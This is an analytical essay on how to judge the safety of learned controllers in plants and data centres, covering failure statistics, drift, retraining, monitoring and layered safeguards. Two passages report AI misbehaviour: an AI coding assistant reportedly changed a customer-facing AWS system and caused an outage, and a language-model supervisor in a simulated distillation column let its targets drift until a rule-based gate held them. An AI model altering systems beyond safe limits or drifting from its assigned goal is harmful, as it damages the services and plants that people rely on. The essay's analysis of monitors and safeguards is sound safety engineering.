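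Suppose each of the two server rooms contributed 1,000 of the 2,000 hours. If the policy fails equally often in both, the limit of one failure per 667 hours applies to each. If the rooms differ, that limit applies only to their average failure rate, and one room could have a failure every 333 hours while the other has none. The rooms have different numbers of cooling units and separate training records, so there is no strong reason to assume equal rates.

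### Combining the record with other evidence

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined the same problem in 1993, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They agreed that testing alone could not support claims of very high reliability, and asked how much other evidence could add, such as the quality of the development process or the record of similar systems. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with test results. Before the trial, the analyst describes the unknown failure rate with a probability distribution, called the prior, and then updates it with the results.

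If the analyst considers every failure rate equally plausible beforehand, the chance of *t* more hours without failure, after *T* hours without one, is *T*/(*T* + *t*). Four years without failure then give an 80 per cent chance of a fifth, but only a 50 per cent chance of another four.

The same formula gives a higher chance of avoiding failure over shorter periods. After 840 hours without failure, the chance of another 84 is 91 per cent. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) uses this idea to explain how regulators can certify a new aircraft. They cannot have evidence about the fleet's whole lifetime, but at first they need confidence only in the first six months of a few aircraft. Evidence from those months then supports confidence in the next six months of a larger fleet. A plant owner who hands over control in stages does much the same, although the early stages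 still carry any risk the evidence has not ruled out.

The choice of prior can greatly change how many demands software must handle without failure to support a given claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compared two ways of showing that software has a 99 per cent chance of handling its next 46 demands. A prior that treats all failure probabilities as equally likely requires 4,602 demands without a failure. If the assessor instead assigns probabilities only to three broad ranges of failure probability, and assumes the worst within each, the number rises to between 39,000 and 47,000.

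#### A conservative prior, worked through

This second approach is called conservative Bayesian inference. In the version described in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), the assessor supplies little more than one statement, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than our engineering goal". Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system after the trial, so the assessor does not have to defend a complete distribution.

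Suppose the goal is a rate *g*, the assessor's confidence in it is θ, and the claim to be supported is a weaker limit *b*. For a trial without failures, the worst case puts probability θ exactly at *g*. It puts the rest just above *b*, where an unacceptable controller is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. In hours of operation, the confidence in the claim is then at least

$$\frac{\theta e^{-gT}}{\theta e^{-gT} + (1-\theta)e^{-bT}}$$

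If the goal is at most one serious breach in a million hours, and the claim to be shown is fewer than one in 10,000 hours, the ordinary formula requires 30,000 hours without a serious breach to support the claim with 95 per cent confidence. The conservative method gives the following results.

| Confidence in the goal before the trial | Clean hours needed for 95% confidence | Confidence after 2,000 clean hours |
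|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7,500 (10 months) | 91.6% |
| 50% | 29,700 (3.4 years) | 54.9% |
| 10% | 51,900 (5.9 years) | 11.9% |

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for driverless cars. With the ordinary method, it takes 275 million miles without a fatality to show that the cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. With Zhao and colleagues' method, it takes 69 million if the assessor starts out 90 per cent confident that the cars meet a goal a hundred times stricter, and 476 million if the assessor starts out 10 per cent confident.

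The last column of the table shows the weakness of this reply. An assessor who began with 90 per cent confidence has 91.6 per cent after 2,000 hours without failure, so almost all of that confidence came from the prior, which needs its own justification. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, which engineers can verify by established methods. An interlock could serve the same purpose in a plant, but it would give the assessor good grounds for confidence in the protected plant and not necessarily in the learned policy. The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the goal, however long the trial lasts.

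#### Reusing hours after a change

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) uses a related method to estimate how much an earlier record is worth after conditions change. Its example is a driverless car tested in winter and then used in summer. The assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving, because it includes fewer hazardous situations. In this case, 1,000 clean runs in winter provide about as much evidence as 120 in summer. More winter runs add less and less, since they cannot remove the doubt about whether the two seasons are comparable.

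The order of the seasons matters for a cooling plant. An operator who has tested a controller in summer may reasonably believe that winter is no harder, but it is difficult to defend the same belief about summer after a winter test. The method also assumes that the software stays the same, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. It therefore cannot yet be used to decide how much of the 840 hours to carry over to the revised ENEOS policy.

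### Near misses and extreme values

A count of breaches treats a day that peaked at 24.9 °C in the same way as one that peaked at 22. Extreme-value analysis uses the difference. The analyst chooses a high threshold, records how far each day's peak exceeded it, and fits a curve to these excesses. The usual choice is the generalised Pareto distribution,

$$P(\text{excess} > y) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

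where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−*y*/σ). A positive ξ makes large excesses more common, and a negative one means that they cannot pass a certain maximum.

An imaginary server room has a temperature limit of 25 °C. In 83 days, about 2,000 hours, the temperature never reaches the limit, but it passes 24 °C on eight days, by 0.2 °C on average. The zero-failure formula rules out only breach rates above one every 28 days. The excesses above 24 °C seem to show that breaches are much rarer than that, but the estimate depends on the shape of the curve fitted to them.

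| Shape, with the same average excess | Expected time between days above 25 °C |
|---|---|
| ξ = −0.2 | 220 years |
| ξ = 0 | 4.2 years |
| ξ = 0.2 | 1.6 years |

Eight excesses are far too few to tell these shapes apart. With several years of data, the estimate would become useful, and the analyst could track whether the peaks were moving closer to the limit.

The method works only for failures that develop gradually. If a valve jams or a sensor starts sending the wrong value, the room may go from normal to overheated without a series of near misses first. The curve can also be misleading if something changes above the threshold. For example, if the old controller takes over at 24.5 °C, small excesses under the learned policy may not predict the larger ones, which would occur under the old controller.

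Takeovers are another kind of near miss. Zhao and colleagues warn that, for driverless cars, a falling number of takeovers does not prove that safety is improving. As the automation improves, its supervisors may trust it more, pay less attention and fail to step in when they should. A company that reports takeovers as a measure of safety also has an incentive to reduce takeovers instead of risk. Both problems could easily arise in a control room.

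### Pooling many sites

Thirty-four similar sites would together accumulate about 300,000 hours in a year. Running the controller at many sites is the most practical way to collect that many hours in real plants, and it exposes the controller to more varied equipment than one site could. A company with dozens of data centres could do this on its own.

The total is in some respects weaker evidence than 34 years at one site. All the sites go through the same year, and if they are in the same region, they may all have a mild summer. They may also share a software fault, like the leap-year error, that no site has yet triggered. And since sites differ, a year without failure at 34 of them does not guarantee the same at the next. By the same calculation as for the chiller failures, up to about one site in 12 could still have a problem that would cause a failure within a year.

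Pooling published records introduces a further bias, because companies are more likely to announce successful trials. If ten plants try a controller and only the eight without a failure report their results, the pooled record shows no failures even though two plants had them. To avoid this bias, analysts would need a register that includes every site from the day its trial starts.

### A guarantee from 150,000 simulated runs

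Simulation can provide far more test runs than a working plant can. In *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers*, Xie, Krupa and Bemporad (2026) trained a neural network to imitate a model predictive controller for a simulated chemical reactor. The network computes each action more than 3,000 times faster than the original controller. They aimed to show, with 99.9999 per cent confidence, that at most one run in 10,000 would break a temperature or concentration limit, or violate a mathematical condition for settling near the target.

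If δ is the permitted chance of a wrong conclusion (one in a million) and ε the permitted share of bad runs, the number of runs they needed was

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{\epsilon} = \frac{\ln(2{,}000{,}000)}{0.0001} \approx 145{,}087$$

This is the zero-failure bound again, with 14.5 in place of 3 because the required confidence is much higher. They ran 150,000 simulations, and every one stayed within the limits and met the condition. If each run lasted 40 simulated hours, like the training runs, the total was 6 million hours, or nearly 700 years of reactor operation.

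In simulation, the conditions that are so hard to meet in the field hold almost by construction. The computer draws every run independently from the same distribution, the policy never changes, and the program can check the reactor's true state at each step. Researchers can also look for failures that no plant owner would permit. When Xie and colleagues repeated the exercise with a weaker controller that looked only one step ahead, both that controller and the networks trained to imitate it failed from 691 of 2,000 starting points.

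The guarantee applies to new runs drawn from the same distribution. These runs begin in states produced by one start-up procedure, keep the target concentration fixed, and have measurement noise that never exceeds 0.04 units. The equations of the simulated reactor are exact, its cooling jacket always reaches the commanded temperature, and no sensor drifts. More runs would tighten the guarantee for the simulated reactor but would not extend it to a real one.

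A rough calculation shows how much situations missing from the simulation could raise the limit on the failure rate. A limit of one bad run in 10,000, at 40 hours each, is one failure in 400,000 hours, which would be within the range for SIL 1. Suppose that in a real reactor, one run in 1,000 includes a stuck valve, which the simulation never did. Nothing is known about how the policy handles a stuck valve, so a cautious analyst has to count all those runs as possible failures. The limit then rises to about 11 runs in 10,000, or one failure in 36,000 hours. Another million simulated runs without a stuck valve would barely change this limit, but a few hundred with a realistic one could lower it considerably.

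## How can a controller that passed its trial become unsafe later?

A record of safe operation covers only one controller in one plant over one period. The plant keeps changing after the trial ends, so a controller that was safe in the trial may later take unsafe actions even if nobody has altered it. Luo and colleagues describe several such changes at the two sites of their chiller trials.

### What changes around the controller

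As minerals, biofilm, dirt and corrosion build up on a chiller's heat exchangers, the chiller loses capacity and efficiency over months to years. Cleaning restores the efficiency at once. A model trained on clean machines overestimates how much dirty ones will cool, so the controller may choose settings that leave the water too warm. After a cleaning, a model trained on dirty machines underestimates the cooling, and the controller cools too much, which is the safer error.

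The temperature sensors also drifted. When only one chiller is running, the sensor at its outlet and the sensor in the common supply pipe measure nearly the same water, so their readings should match. Luo and colleagues found that the readings often differed, and that the relationship between them jumped when somebody recalibrated the chiller sensors. Several times during the trials, engineers also edited the software that turns the controller's actions into equipment commands. After an edit, the same action can have a different effect on the plant.

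A facility's loads can also change after the trial. In 2022, Luo and colleagues described the cooling demand of a Google data centre as relatively stable. By August 2026, rapid swings in power demand were wearing out batteries, generators and cooling systems, according to *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026). A cooling policy trained on steadier loads would have had no data on such swings. Feedstock also varies in chemical plants. The policy at ENEOS Materials handled daily changes in feedstock composition during its first year, according to Control Global, but a new supplier could still deliver feedstock outside that range.

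Some changes have no obvious cause. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, describe a hotel that in December 2025 used 26 per cent more energy than a year earlier for the same peak outdoor heat and humidity. At a second hotel, they found that the training records lacked the status of the fans in the room cooling units, so the fans were treated as always on, but they were off in 23 per cent of the live readings.

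### One sensor error, traced through the loop

At one of the Trane sites, the water in the common supply pipe had to stay at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C). Each chiller held its setpoint using its own outlet sensor, which read 2 °F higher than the sensor in the common pipe. With a setpoint of 45 °F, the common sensor measured 43 °F, so the water was colder than necessary. The learned controller learned to send 47 °F, which still met the limit. Luo and colleagues list this among the improvements the controller found.

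The first two rows of the table show what happened at the site, assuming the common sensor was correct. The last two are hypothetical.

| Situation | Setpoint sent | True water temperature | Common sensor | Breach in the log? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiller sensor reads 2 °F high, cautious setpoint | 45 °F | 43 °F | 43 °F | No |
| Chiller sensor reads 2 °F high, learned setpoint | 47 °F | 45 °F | 45 °F | No |
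| A technician has corrected the chiller sensor | 47 °F | 47 °F | 47 °F | Yes |
| The common sensor was the faulty one, reading 2 °F low | 47 °F | 47 °F | 45 °F | No |

In the third row, correct maintenance causes the breach. The policy sends the same setpoint as before the maintenance, but the chiller now reaches it accurately, so the supply water is 2 °F too warm. The safety margin may not help, because all ten of the controller's networks learned from data with the old offset and could all make the same wrong prediction. If the networks rely on the latest reading from the common pipe, they may correct the error within a few steps. If they have learned a fixed relationship between setpoint and result, the error will continue until the building's system returns control to the old rules.

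The last row is worse for anyone relying on the trial record. When two sensors disagree, the readings alone do not show which one is right. If the common sensor was wrong, the water was too warm throughout, even though the log shows no breach. Recalibrating that sensor would cast doubt on every earlier hour analysts had counted as safe.

Even frequent retraining can be slow to correct the offset if the training data include old readings. Luo and colleagues retrained their model daily on all the data collected so far. Suppose the records contain 60 days with the 2 °F offset, and a simple model estimates the offset as the average over all days. A week after the recalibration, the estimate would still be 1.8 °F, and after 60 days it would be 1 °F. Engineers can avoid this delay by logging each recalibration and correcting or discarding the older readings.

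### Frozen or retrained

A frozen policy keeps its record of safe hours, but the plant gradually changes from what it was when those hours were recorded. Retraining makes the policy fit the current plant better, but it also produces a new controller, whose count of failure-free hours restarts at zero under the strict rule of Daniels and Tudor. The table compares three retraining schedules over four years of continuous running.

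| | Retrained daily | Retrained every three months | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions in four years | 1,461 | 16 | 1 |
| Longest run of one version | 24 hours | about 2,190 hours | 35,040 hours |
| Failure rate not excluded by a clean run (95% confidence) | one per 8 hours | one per 730 hours | one per 11,680 hours |
| Greatest age of the newest training data | about a day | about three months, plus testing time | four years |
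| Time for checks before an update | hours | weeks | no updates |

Every update can also introduce a fault. If each update has a one-in-a-thousand chance of adding a serious fault that the checks miss, daily retraining has a 77 per cent chance of adding at least one in four years. With quarterly retraining, the chance is under 2 per cent. A daily update is probably less risky than a quarterly one because it changes less, but its risk would have to be about 90 times lower for the two schedules to be equally risky.

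A policy that keeps learning can move a long way, as Ali and colleagues found with a system that retrains each night on a small computer in a hotel. In a replay of 60 days, the version built to their original specification moved its valve commands 49 to 90 percentage points away from the incumbent controller's. They then added a penalty for departing from the deployed policy's actions. The system has so far run only in shadow mode, so neither version has affected guests.

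*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a month-long trial in a house, where the learned controller updated its model of the house as it ran. One parameter, representing the area through which sunshine warms the rooms, drifted below zero, as if sunshine cooled the house. The researchers had not deliberately varied the heating to obtain informative data, and the equipment did not always carry out the action the controller selected.

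Continual learning is easier for forecasting than for control, because the next reading shows how far off a forecast was, but no reading shows what an untried valve position would have done. A separate program in the hotel system predicts temperatures five minutes ahead and updates itself after every reading. Over 18 months of replayed records, its average error was between 0.16 and 0.45 °C, depending on the type of equipment. For control, Schoellig and colleagues still list how to learn continually while preserving closed-loop guarantees as a problem for future research.

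### Checks before each update

Engineers can run a fixed set of regression tests on every new version of the controller. The set can include the tests of known physical relationships that Luo and colleagues used, plus a test for each fault found in operation. These tests take little time, so engineers can run them even when the controller is retrained daily.

Engineers can also replay the same stored readings through both versions of the controller and examine the moments at which the versions' actions differ most. The old readings must be comparable with the new ones, however. If a technician recalibrated a sensor in June, a policy trained for the corrected sensor may respond wrongly to May's readings even though it responds correctly to current ones.

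A new shadow period tests the updated version with live sensors, but it conflicts with frequent retraining. If every version spends 14 days in shadow mode, its newest training data are two weeks old when it takes over. Daily retraining would also require running 14 candidates at once.

Ali and colleagues' nightly procedure omits this delay. Training starts at 2 a.m., and the program then scores the new policy on Sunday data held out of training. If the policy passes, it replaces the old file between two control decisions. Scoring only on Sundays is a weakness, because a hotel's occupancy may differ on weekdays. Engineers can restore the earlier version by copying a file, but this helps only if the plant still resembles the one that version was trained for.

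One of their criteria for a four-week test is more robust. The typical difference between the new policy's valve commands and the original policy's must not exceed five percentage points. Comparing each version only with the previous night's would let small changes add up. A policy that moved one point a night in the same direction could pass every comparison and be 30 points from the original after a month.

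### Signs that the controller no longer fits the plant

The simplest monitor checks whether inputs are missing, stuck, in the wrong units or outside the range of the training data. Luo and colleagues found most of these faults in their data. Automatic checks caught many of them during control, but engineers noticed others only by watching the controller closely or after control had returned to the old rules. A range check would also miss the recalibration in the example, because 45 and 47 °F are both ordinary readings.

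Engineers can also watch for growing disagreement among several models, and count how often a limit blocks or changes the policy's action. A rising count may mean that the policy has drifted or that somebody has tightened the limits.

Prediction error is the most direct sign of a changed plant. Suppose engineers compare predicted and measured supply temperature every hour, and the error normally has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 °F. The rule is to raise an alarm if the error exceeds 1.5 °F, three standard deviations, in the same direction for two hours running. With normally distributed errors, the chance of exceeding the threshold in a given direction is 0.00135 per hour. If successive hours are independent, the chance of a false alarm is

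$$2 \times 0.00135^2 = 3.6 \times 10^{-6} \text{ per hour}$$

or about one in 31 years. Applied to all 24 of the constrained measurements in the chiller trials, the rule gives one false alarm every 16 months. An alarm after a single hour above the threshold would give about 1.6 a day, and operators would soon ignore it.

Real errors are rarely independent. If each hour's error has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, the 24 monitors together produce two or three false alarms a month. Engineers therefore need to set the threshold from the errors they record, not from the formula alone.

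If errors are independent, the rule would detect a sudden 2 °F shift after 2.6 hours on average, but it would take about 82 days to detect a steady 0.5 °F offset. Slow drift therefore needs a second rule, such as a limit on the weekly average error. The monitor also needs a fixed reference model. If engineers compare the measurements with a model they retrain every day, the model gradually fits the drift, and the error stays small while the sensor gets worse.

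A monitor is useful only if its threshold triggers action in time. Once the hotel system controls the valves, it will automatically return a unit to shadow mode when the unit's measured violation rate reaches 60 per cent, so a policy that missed its target half the time would stay in control. That violation rate might be tolerable for room temperature in a hotel, but it would hardly be tolerable for a chemical reactor.

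### Operators who rarely take over

Before the learned controller took over the distillation column at ENEOS Materials, operators adjusted the column's two valves about 32 times in an eight-hour shift. They now adjust them only when the controller is off. An operator who joined after early 2022 may never have controlled the column by hand for a full shift. If five crews share the work and the controller fails once a year, each crew faces a failure about once every five years.

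Yokogawa says the operators who were nervous during the first run now feel comfortable with the program, and an employee put its reliability at "100%". Such trust could make them slower to suspect the program when something goes wrong. A drifting sensor makes the problem harder to notice, because the operator's screen shows the same wrong value that the program receives.

The plant's staff also say they learn new ways to run the column by watching the program, but watching doesn't give them practice at running it themselves. They add that a person cannot work both valves at the same time, as the program does. A return to manual control would therefore give people with less practice a harder job.

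The published accounts of the ENEOS, Trane and Chinese data-centre trials do not measure how quickly operators noticed a fault or how well they controlled the plant afterwards. Owners could measure both by staging mild faults on a training simulator. Data centres may soon have no operators on site to practise. Uptime Institute's *AI and cooling* (2025) describes a move towards unstaffed facilities, beginning with their cooling systems.

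### What happened to conventional advanced control

Refineries and chemical plants have used model predictive control for decades, usually with models that engineers fitted to data from plant tests. This history is the best available evidence of how a controller based on plant data performs as it ages.

Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* reports that such applications commonly deliver only half of their original value within three years. Within five, the owner often starts a project that closely resembles the first one. The article divides applications into four groups:

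- 25 per cent fail within months of starting up.
- 40 per cent fail within about three years, with inadequate support and no monitoring.
- 25 per cent keep delivering reduced benefits, with good support but no monitoring.
- 10 per cent deliver increased benefits, with adequate support and online monitoring.

Another article in Control Global similarly reports that owners turn off about 65 per cent of projects in the second and third years when nobody regularly maintains the models. These figures come from an industry that sells maintenance services and software, so they may overstate the problem. They also measure lost benefits and disuse, not accidents.

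A controller can become unsafe after its trial because of changes like those at the Trane sites. A fouled heat exchanger or a new production rate can make its model wrong, and badly tuned local loops and sticking valves degrade the control layer above them. If the market changes, a plant that used to sell everything it made may cut production to save costs, and the controller then has to work against different limits from those that applied during commissioning. The engineers who built the controller have often moved to other projects by then.

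Operators can also disable a controller gradually. In *Switching off*, the control consultant Boder recalls a refinery whose optimiser had long stood unused. Operators had tightened the limits on flows, temperatures and pressures one by one until the program could no longer optimise anything. A count of actions blocked by limits would probably have shown this early. Boder has also met operators who switched a controller off because they had missed the training, which he considers a legitimate reason. *Reliability Monitoring for Advanced Process Control Implementations* reports that staff sometimes wrongly blame the controller for an incident and disable it, and that eventually nobody remembers it exists.

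Learned controllers depend on the same sensors, valves and staff as conventional controllers, so they will probably deteriorate in similar ways. Automatic retraining may keep their models up to date at less cost, but valves will still need repair and new operators will still need training.

A controller's years in service can overstate how long it has actually run. Oil & Gas Journal cites average uptimes of 86 per cent in a Shell survey and 77 per cent at ethylene plants. At 77 per cent, a controller "in use" for four years has run for about 27,000 of the 35,040 hours in that period. Boder notes that operators can return to manual control during a major disturbance, so the controller may have been off during some of the most difficult conditions.

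### Reported incidents

Public reports of a learned controller causing an accident or shutdown in a plant, building or data centre are very hard to find. Their scarcity is only weak evidence of safety, because few learned controllers run in live facilities and an incident report may not mention the control program.

Several reports of AI-related failures do not involve learned plant controllers. OECD's *AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) is an entry in an AI incident monitor about damage from AI systems' fluctuating power demand. Capacity's *AWS outage linked to its own AI tools* (2026) describes a 13-hour outage in December 2025, after Amazon engineers reportedly let an AI coding assistant change a system that customers used. A similar tool could edit the software between a learned policy and its equipment.

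Cooling failures can have serious effects, yet public reports may not describe the control system. In late 2025, a failure at a CyrusOne data centre near Chicago stopped trading at CME Group, a large futures exchange, reportedly for more than ten hours. Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* refers to a cooling failure tied to the chiller plant. Nothing in that description suggests a learned controller was involved, but a failure caused by a wrong command could be reported in the same way as one caused by a broken machine.

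Industry statistics have the same limitation. Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (2026) classifies outages by the equipment that failed, and finds that failures of backup power supplies, transfer switches and generators dominate. The Energy Incident Register, the source for DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024*, tracks fires and power failures. An incident in which a controller let a server room overheat might fit neither category.

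Existing legal duties would reveal only some incidents. The OSHA process safety standard requires employers to investigate any incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release of a hazardous chemical. They must keep the investigation report for five years but need not publish it. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, but a cooling or process controller may not count as high-risk if it is not a safety component.

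A duty to report problems with learned controllers would have to cover events that cause no harm. Operators would report each time a safeguard or a person took over from the program, along with the program's version, when it was last retrained and any recent maintenance. At the Trane sites, such reports could have shown whether control returned to the old rules more often after someone recalibrated a sensor.

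## What protects the facility when the controller is wrong?

A learned controller will sometimes choose a bad action, perhaps because its model is out of date, a sensor has drifted or the plant is in a state missing from the controller's training data. The harm this does depends on the safeguards around the controller. The table lists the usual safeguards in the order they act, though few facilities have all of them.

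| Safeguard | What it does | What it depends on | How it can fail together with the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output limits | Keep each command within a fixed range | A range that suits present conditions | Commands within the range add up to harm |
| Rate limits | Prevent sudden changes in a command | A rate that is gentle on equipment but fast enough in an emergency | They delay a correct response to the controller's earlier mistake |
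| Safety filter | Replaces an action that it predicts will lead out of the safe states | A model of the plant and live readings | Its model comes from the same records, or it reads the same faulty sensor |
| Fallback controller | Takes over when the learned one is switched off | Working sensors and valves, and up-to-date tuning | A stuck valve defeats both controllers |
| Alarms and operators | Bring in a person | A correct reading, enough time and practice | The operator's screen shows the same wrong value |
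| Interlock | Stops or blocks equipment at a limit | Its sensor and logic, and nobody having bypassed it | It shares a sensor or computer with the controller |
| Safety instrumented system | Brings the plant to a safe state | Separate sensors, logic and actuators, and regular tests | It closes the same valve as the controller, or both lose power |
| Physical relief | Lets out excess pressure through a valve or bursting disc | The size and condition of the device | The controller causes a larger flow than the device can carry |

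Output and rate limits are simple to enforce but do little against slow errors. In the tank example, the biased policy always set the outflow 0.4 points below the inflow. Its commands stayed within the permitted range and changed no faster than the inflow did, so neither limit would have kept the tank from filling.

A learned controller can also weaken the later safeguards while working as intended. In the hypothetical large server room, the air took 100 seconds to warm by 5 °C after all cooling stopped. If a policy saves fan power by running that room 3 °C warmer, only 2 °C of margin remains, which lasts 40 seconds. The fallback controller, the operators and the interlocks then have less time to act.

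### How a safety filter chooses an action

A plant can be within all its limits and still be unsafe. For example, a reactor may be below its maximum temperature but heating up faster than its cooling can handle. A safety filter therefore uses a set of safe states, from each of which some permitted action keeps the plant in the set. The filter allows an action if the plant would stay in this set, and otherwise changes the action as little as possible to keep it there.

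Schoellig and colleagues describe several ways to do this. One uses a control barrier function *b*(*x*), which is zero or more for every safe state *x* and negative elsewhere. If the policy proposes the action *u*_des, the filter solves

$$u^\star = \arg\min_u \|u-u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad b\big(f(x,u)\big)-b(x) \ge -\alpha\big(b(x)\big)$$

where *f* predicts the next state and α sets how much of the remaining margin one step may use up.

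For the tank, the margin is *b* = 70 − *L*, where *L* is the level in per cent. Suppose each step may use up a fifth of the margin. At a level of 60, the level may rise by 2 points, so the filter allows the biased policy's action, which raises it by only 0.2. The filter starts to intervene at 69 per cent. At 69.5, the level may rise by only 0.1, so the filter increases the outflow by 0.2 points. The level then creeps towards 70 without exceeding it. The tank stays nearly full because the filter only enforces the limit and does not return the level to its target.

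A suitable function *b* is hard to find for most nonlinear plants. A predictive safety filter avoids the problem by planning ahead at every decision:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{T-1}} \|u_0-u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_0=x,\;\; x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\;\; g(x_i,u_i)\le 0,\;\; x_T\in S_f$$

The filter searches for a backup plan that respects the limits *g* for *T* steps and ends in *S*_f, a small set of states from which a simple controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely. If such a plan can start with the policy's action, the filter applies that action unchanged. Otherwise it applies the closest action that can start such a plan. This takes more computing during operation than a barrier function. A related method, model predictive shielding, simulates a fixed backup controller instead of searching for a plan. It switches to the backup controller if the policy's action would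 lead to a state from which that controller could not keep the plant within its limits.

Both formulas rely on *f* being correct. Designers can allow for errors of a known size by tightening the limits, for example by treating 68 per cent as the tank's maximum. But errors may grow after designers estimate them. At the Trane site with the sensor offset, once a technician had corrected the sensor, a filter trained on the old readings would have allowed the policy's 47 °F setpoint.

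### A gate over a language-model supervisor

In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) tested a rule-based safeguard of this kind on a simulated distillation column. Every five minutes, a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, proposed purity targets for the column's top and bottom products. An MPC program worked towards those targets, so the language model never moved a valve directly. Before new targets took effect, the safeguard simulated the next 30 minutes from a copy of the column's state and checked nine limits on purity, liquid levels, flows and actuators. If the simulation broke a limit, the safeguard kept the last targets it had accepted and logged the reason.

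Without the gate, the language model sometimes failed badly. When the feed flow rose by a fifth at one operating point, the model treated the column's disturbed state as the new goal in six of ten runs and kept moving its targets to match. In one case, impurity in the bottom product rose to 69 per cent, when it should have been 1 per cent. The gate cut the worst accumulated purity error from 11.5 to 0.77. MPC with fixed targets scored about 0.38 on a wider set of disturbances.

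The gate limited the damage but did not undo it. Each early step of the drift looked harmless over 30 minutes, so the gate accepted it. By the time the simulation reached a limit, the last accepted target had drifted too, and the gate held the column there. None of the runs that Rosenthal checked returned to the original target within the hour. Adding one instruction to the prompt made the goal clear and prevented the failure in all ten runs.

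In a broader test of 200 runs, the gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals:

- 318 blocks replaced an off-target proposal with the correct target.
- 221 blocks replaced the correct target with itself.
- 51 blocks came at the first step, when there was no earlier target to fall back on, and ended the run.

Most of these blocks had little to do with danger. The purity target for the top product was 99 per cent, which was also the upper limit, so an overshoot of less than a tenth of a percentage point counted as a violation. The placement of the limit accounts for 534 of the 590 blocks. At one operating point, the gate rejected the correct target at the start of all 50 runs. Only 56 blocks had any other trigger, so at least 262 of the 318 useful corrections also happened because of the badly placed limit. Rosenthal recommends setting targets slightly inside the limits, but the gate might then let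 through many of the off-target proposals that it had usefully corrected.

The gate also had the advantage of using the simulated column itself as its model and receiving the column's exact state, so only future disturbances were uncertain. In a real plant, it would have to rely on sensor readings and an imperfect model.

The language model had mixed results as a supervisor. Without the gate, its error after disturbances was about ten times that of MPC with fixed targets, but when the column started far from its target, its error was about a third of MPC's. A second language model also handled disturbances worse than MPC, by a factor of about two. Stronger models may well do better, but the badly placed limit and the 30-minute horizon would cause trouble with any supervisor.

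### One stuck sensor

Safeguards add much less protection if the same fault can disable several of them. Suppose the tank's level sensor sticks at 50 per cent while the biased policy is running. The actual level rises by 0.2 points every 15 minutes, but the safety filter still calculates a margin of 20 points and passes every action. The operator's screen shows 50, the high-level alarm stays silent, and an interlock that should stop the inflow at 80 per cent does not act because it reads the same sensor. The tank overflows after about 62 hours.

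Switching to the old controller would stop the level from rising but would not lower it, because at a reading of 50 the controller's rule matches the outflow to the inflow. A separate float switch that shuts off the inflow when the level reaches 80 per cent would act after about 37 hours, whatever the sensor showed.

Two separate sensors can still fail from the same cause. A technician may calibrate both with the same faulty instrument, or dirt may block the pipe that connects both to the vessel. A shared valve is also a weakness. If the safety instrumented system stops a flow by closing the valve that the policy normally adjusts, neither can stop the flow when that valve seizes. Software safeguards that run on the policy's computer stop working if that computer fails.

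People can also remove a safeguard. CISA and its partner agencies list bypassed safety processes among the main risks of AI in industrial control. A learned controller that often trips an interlock could make this more likely, because staff may be tempted to disable the interlock after repeated needless shutdowns.

### Demands and accidents

Engineers estimate the combined effect of safeguards with layer-of-protection analysis. They start with how often something goes wrong, then multiply by the probability that each independent safeguard fails:

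$$\text{accidents per year} = D \times p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots$$

*D* is the number of demands per year, meaning times the safeguards have to act, and each *p* is the probability that one safeguard fails on demand. The table compares two controllers, each backed by a single protection function that fails once in 100 demands.

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Demands per year | 1 | 10 |
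| Accidents per year | 0.01 (one a century) | 0.1 (one a decade) |
| Chance of four years without an accident | 96% | 67% |
| Expected demands in four years | 4 | 40 |

Either controller would probably run for four years without an accident, so such a record is weak evidence of which one the plant has. By the zero-failure formula, it would take 30 accident-free years to rule out a rate of one accident a decade with 95 per cent confidence. Demand counts, which are missing when a plant reports only its accidents, can distinguish the two controllers much sooner. Suppose the owner counts demands for one year and concludes that the controller is like B if there are five or more, and like A if there are fewer. If demands occur independently, this rule misjudges A in 0.4 per cent of cases and B in 3 per cent.

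The number of blocks needs some detail to be useful. In Rosenthal's test, 221 of the 590 blocks changed nothing, so the total alone would make the language model look more dangerous than it was.

A shared cause can matter more than the failure probability itself. Suppose controller A causes one demand a year, but in 5 per cent of cases the reason is a faulty sensor that the protection function also uses. The protection then always fails in those cases, and the accident rate is

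$$0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.0595 \text{ per year}$$

or one accident in 17 years instead of one in 100. Making the protection function ten times more reliable would hardly help, because the shared sensor alone causes an accident every 20 years.

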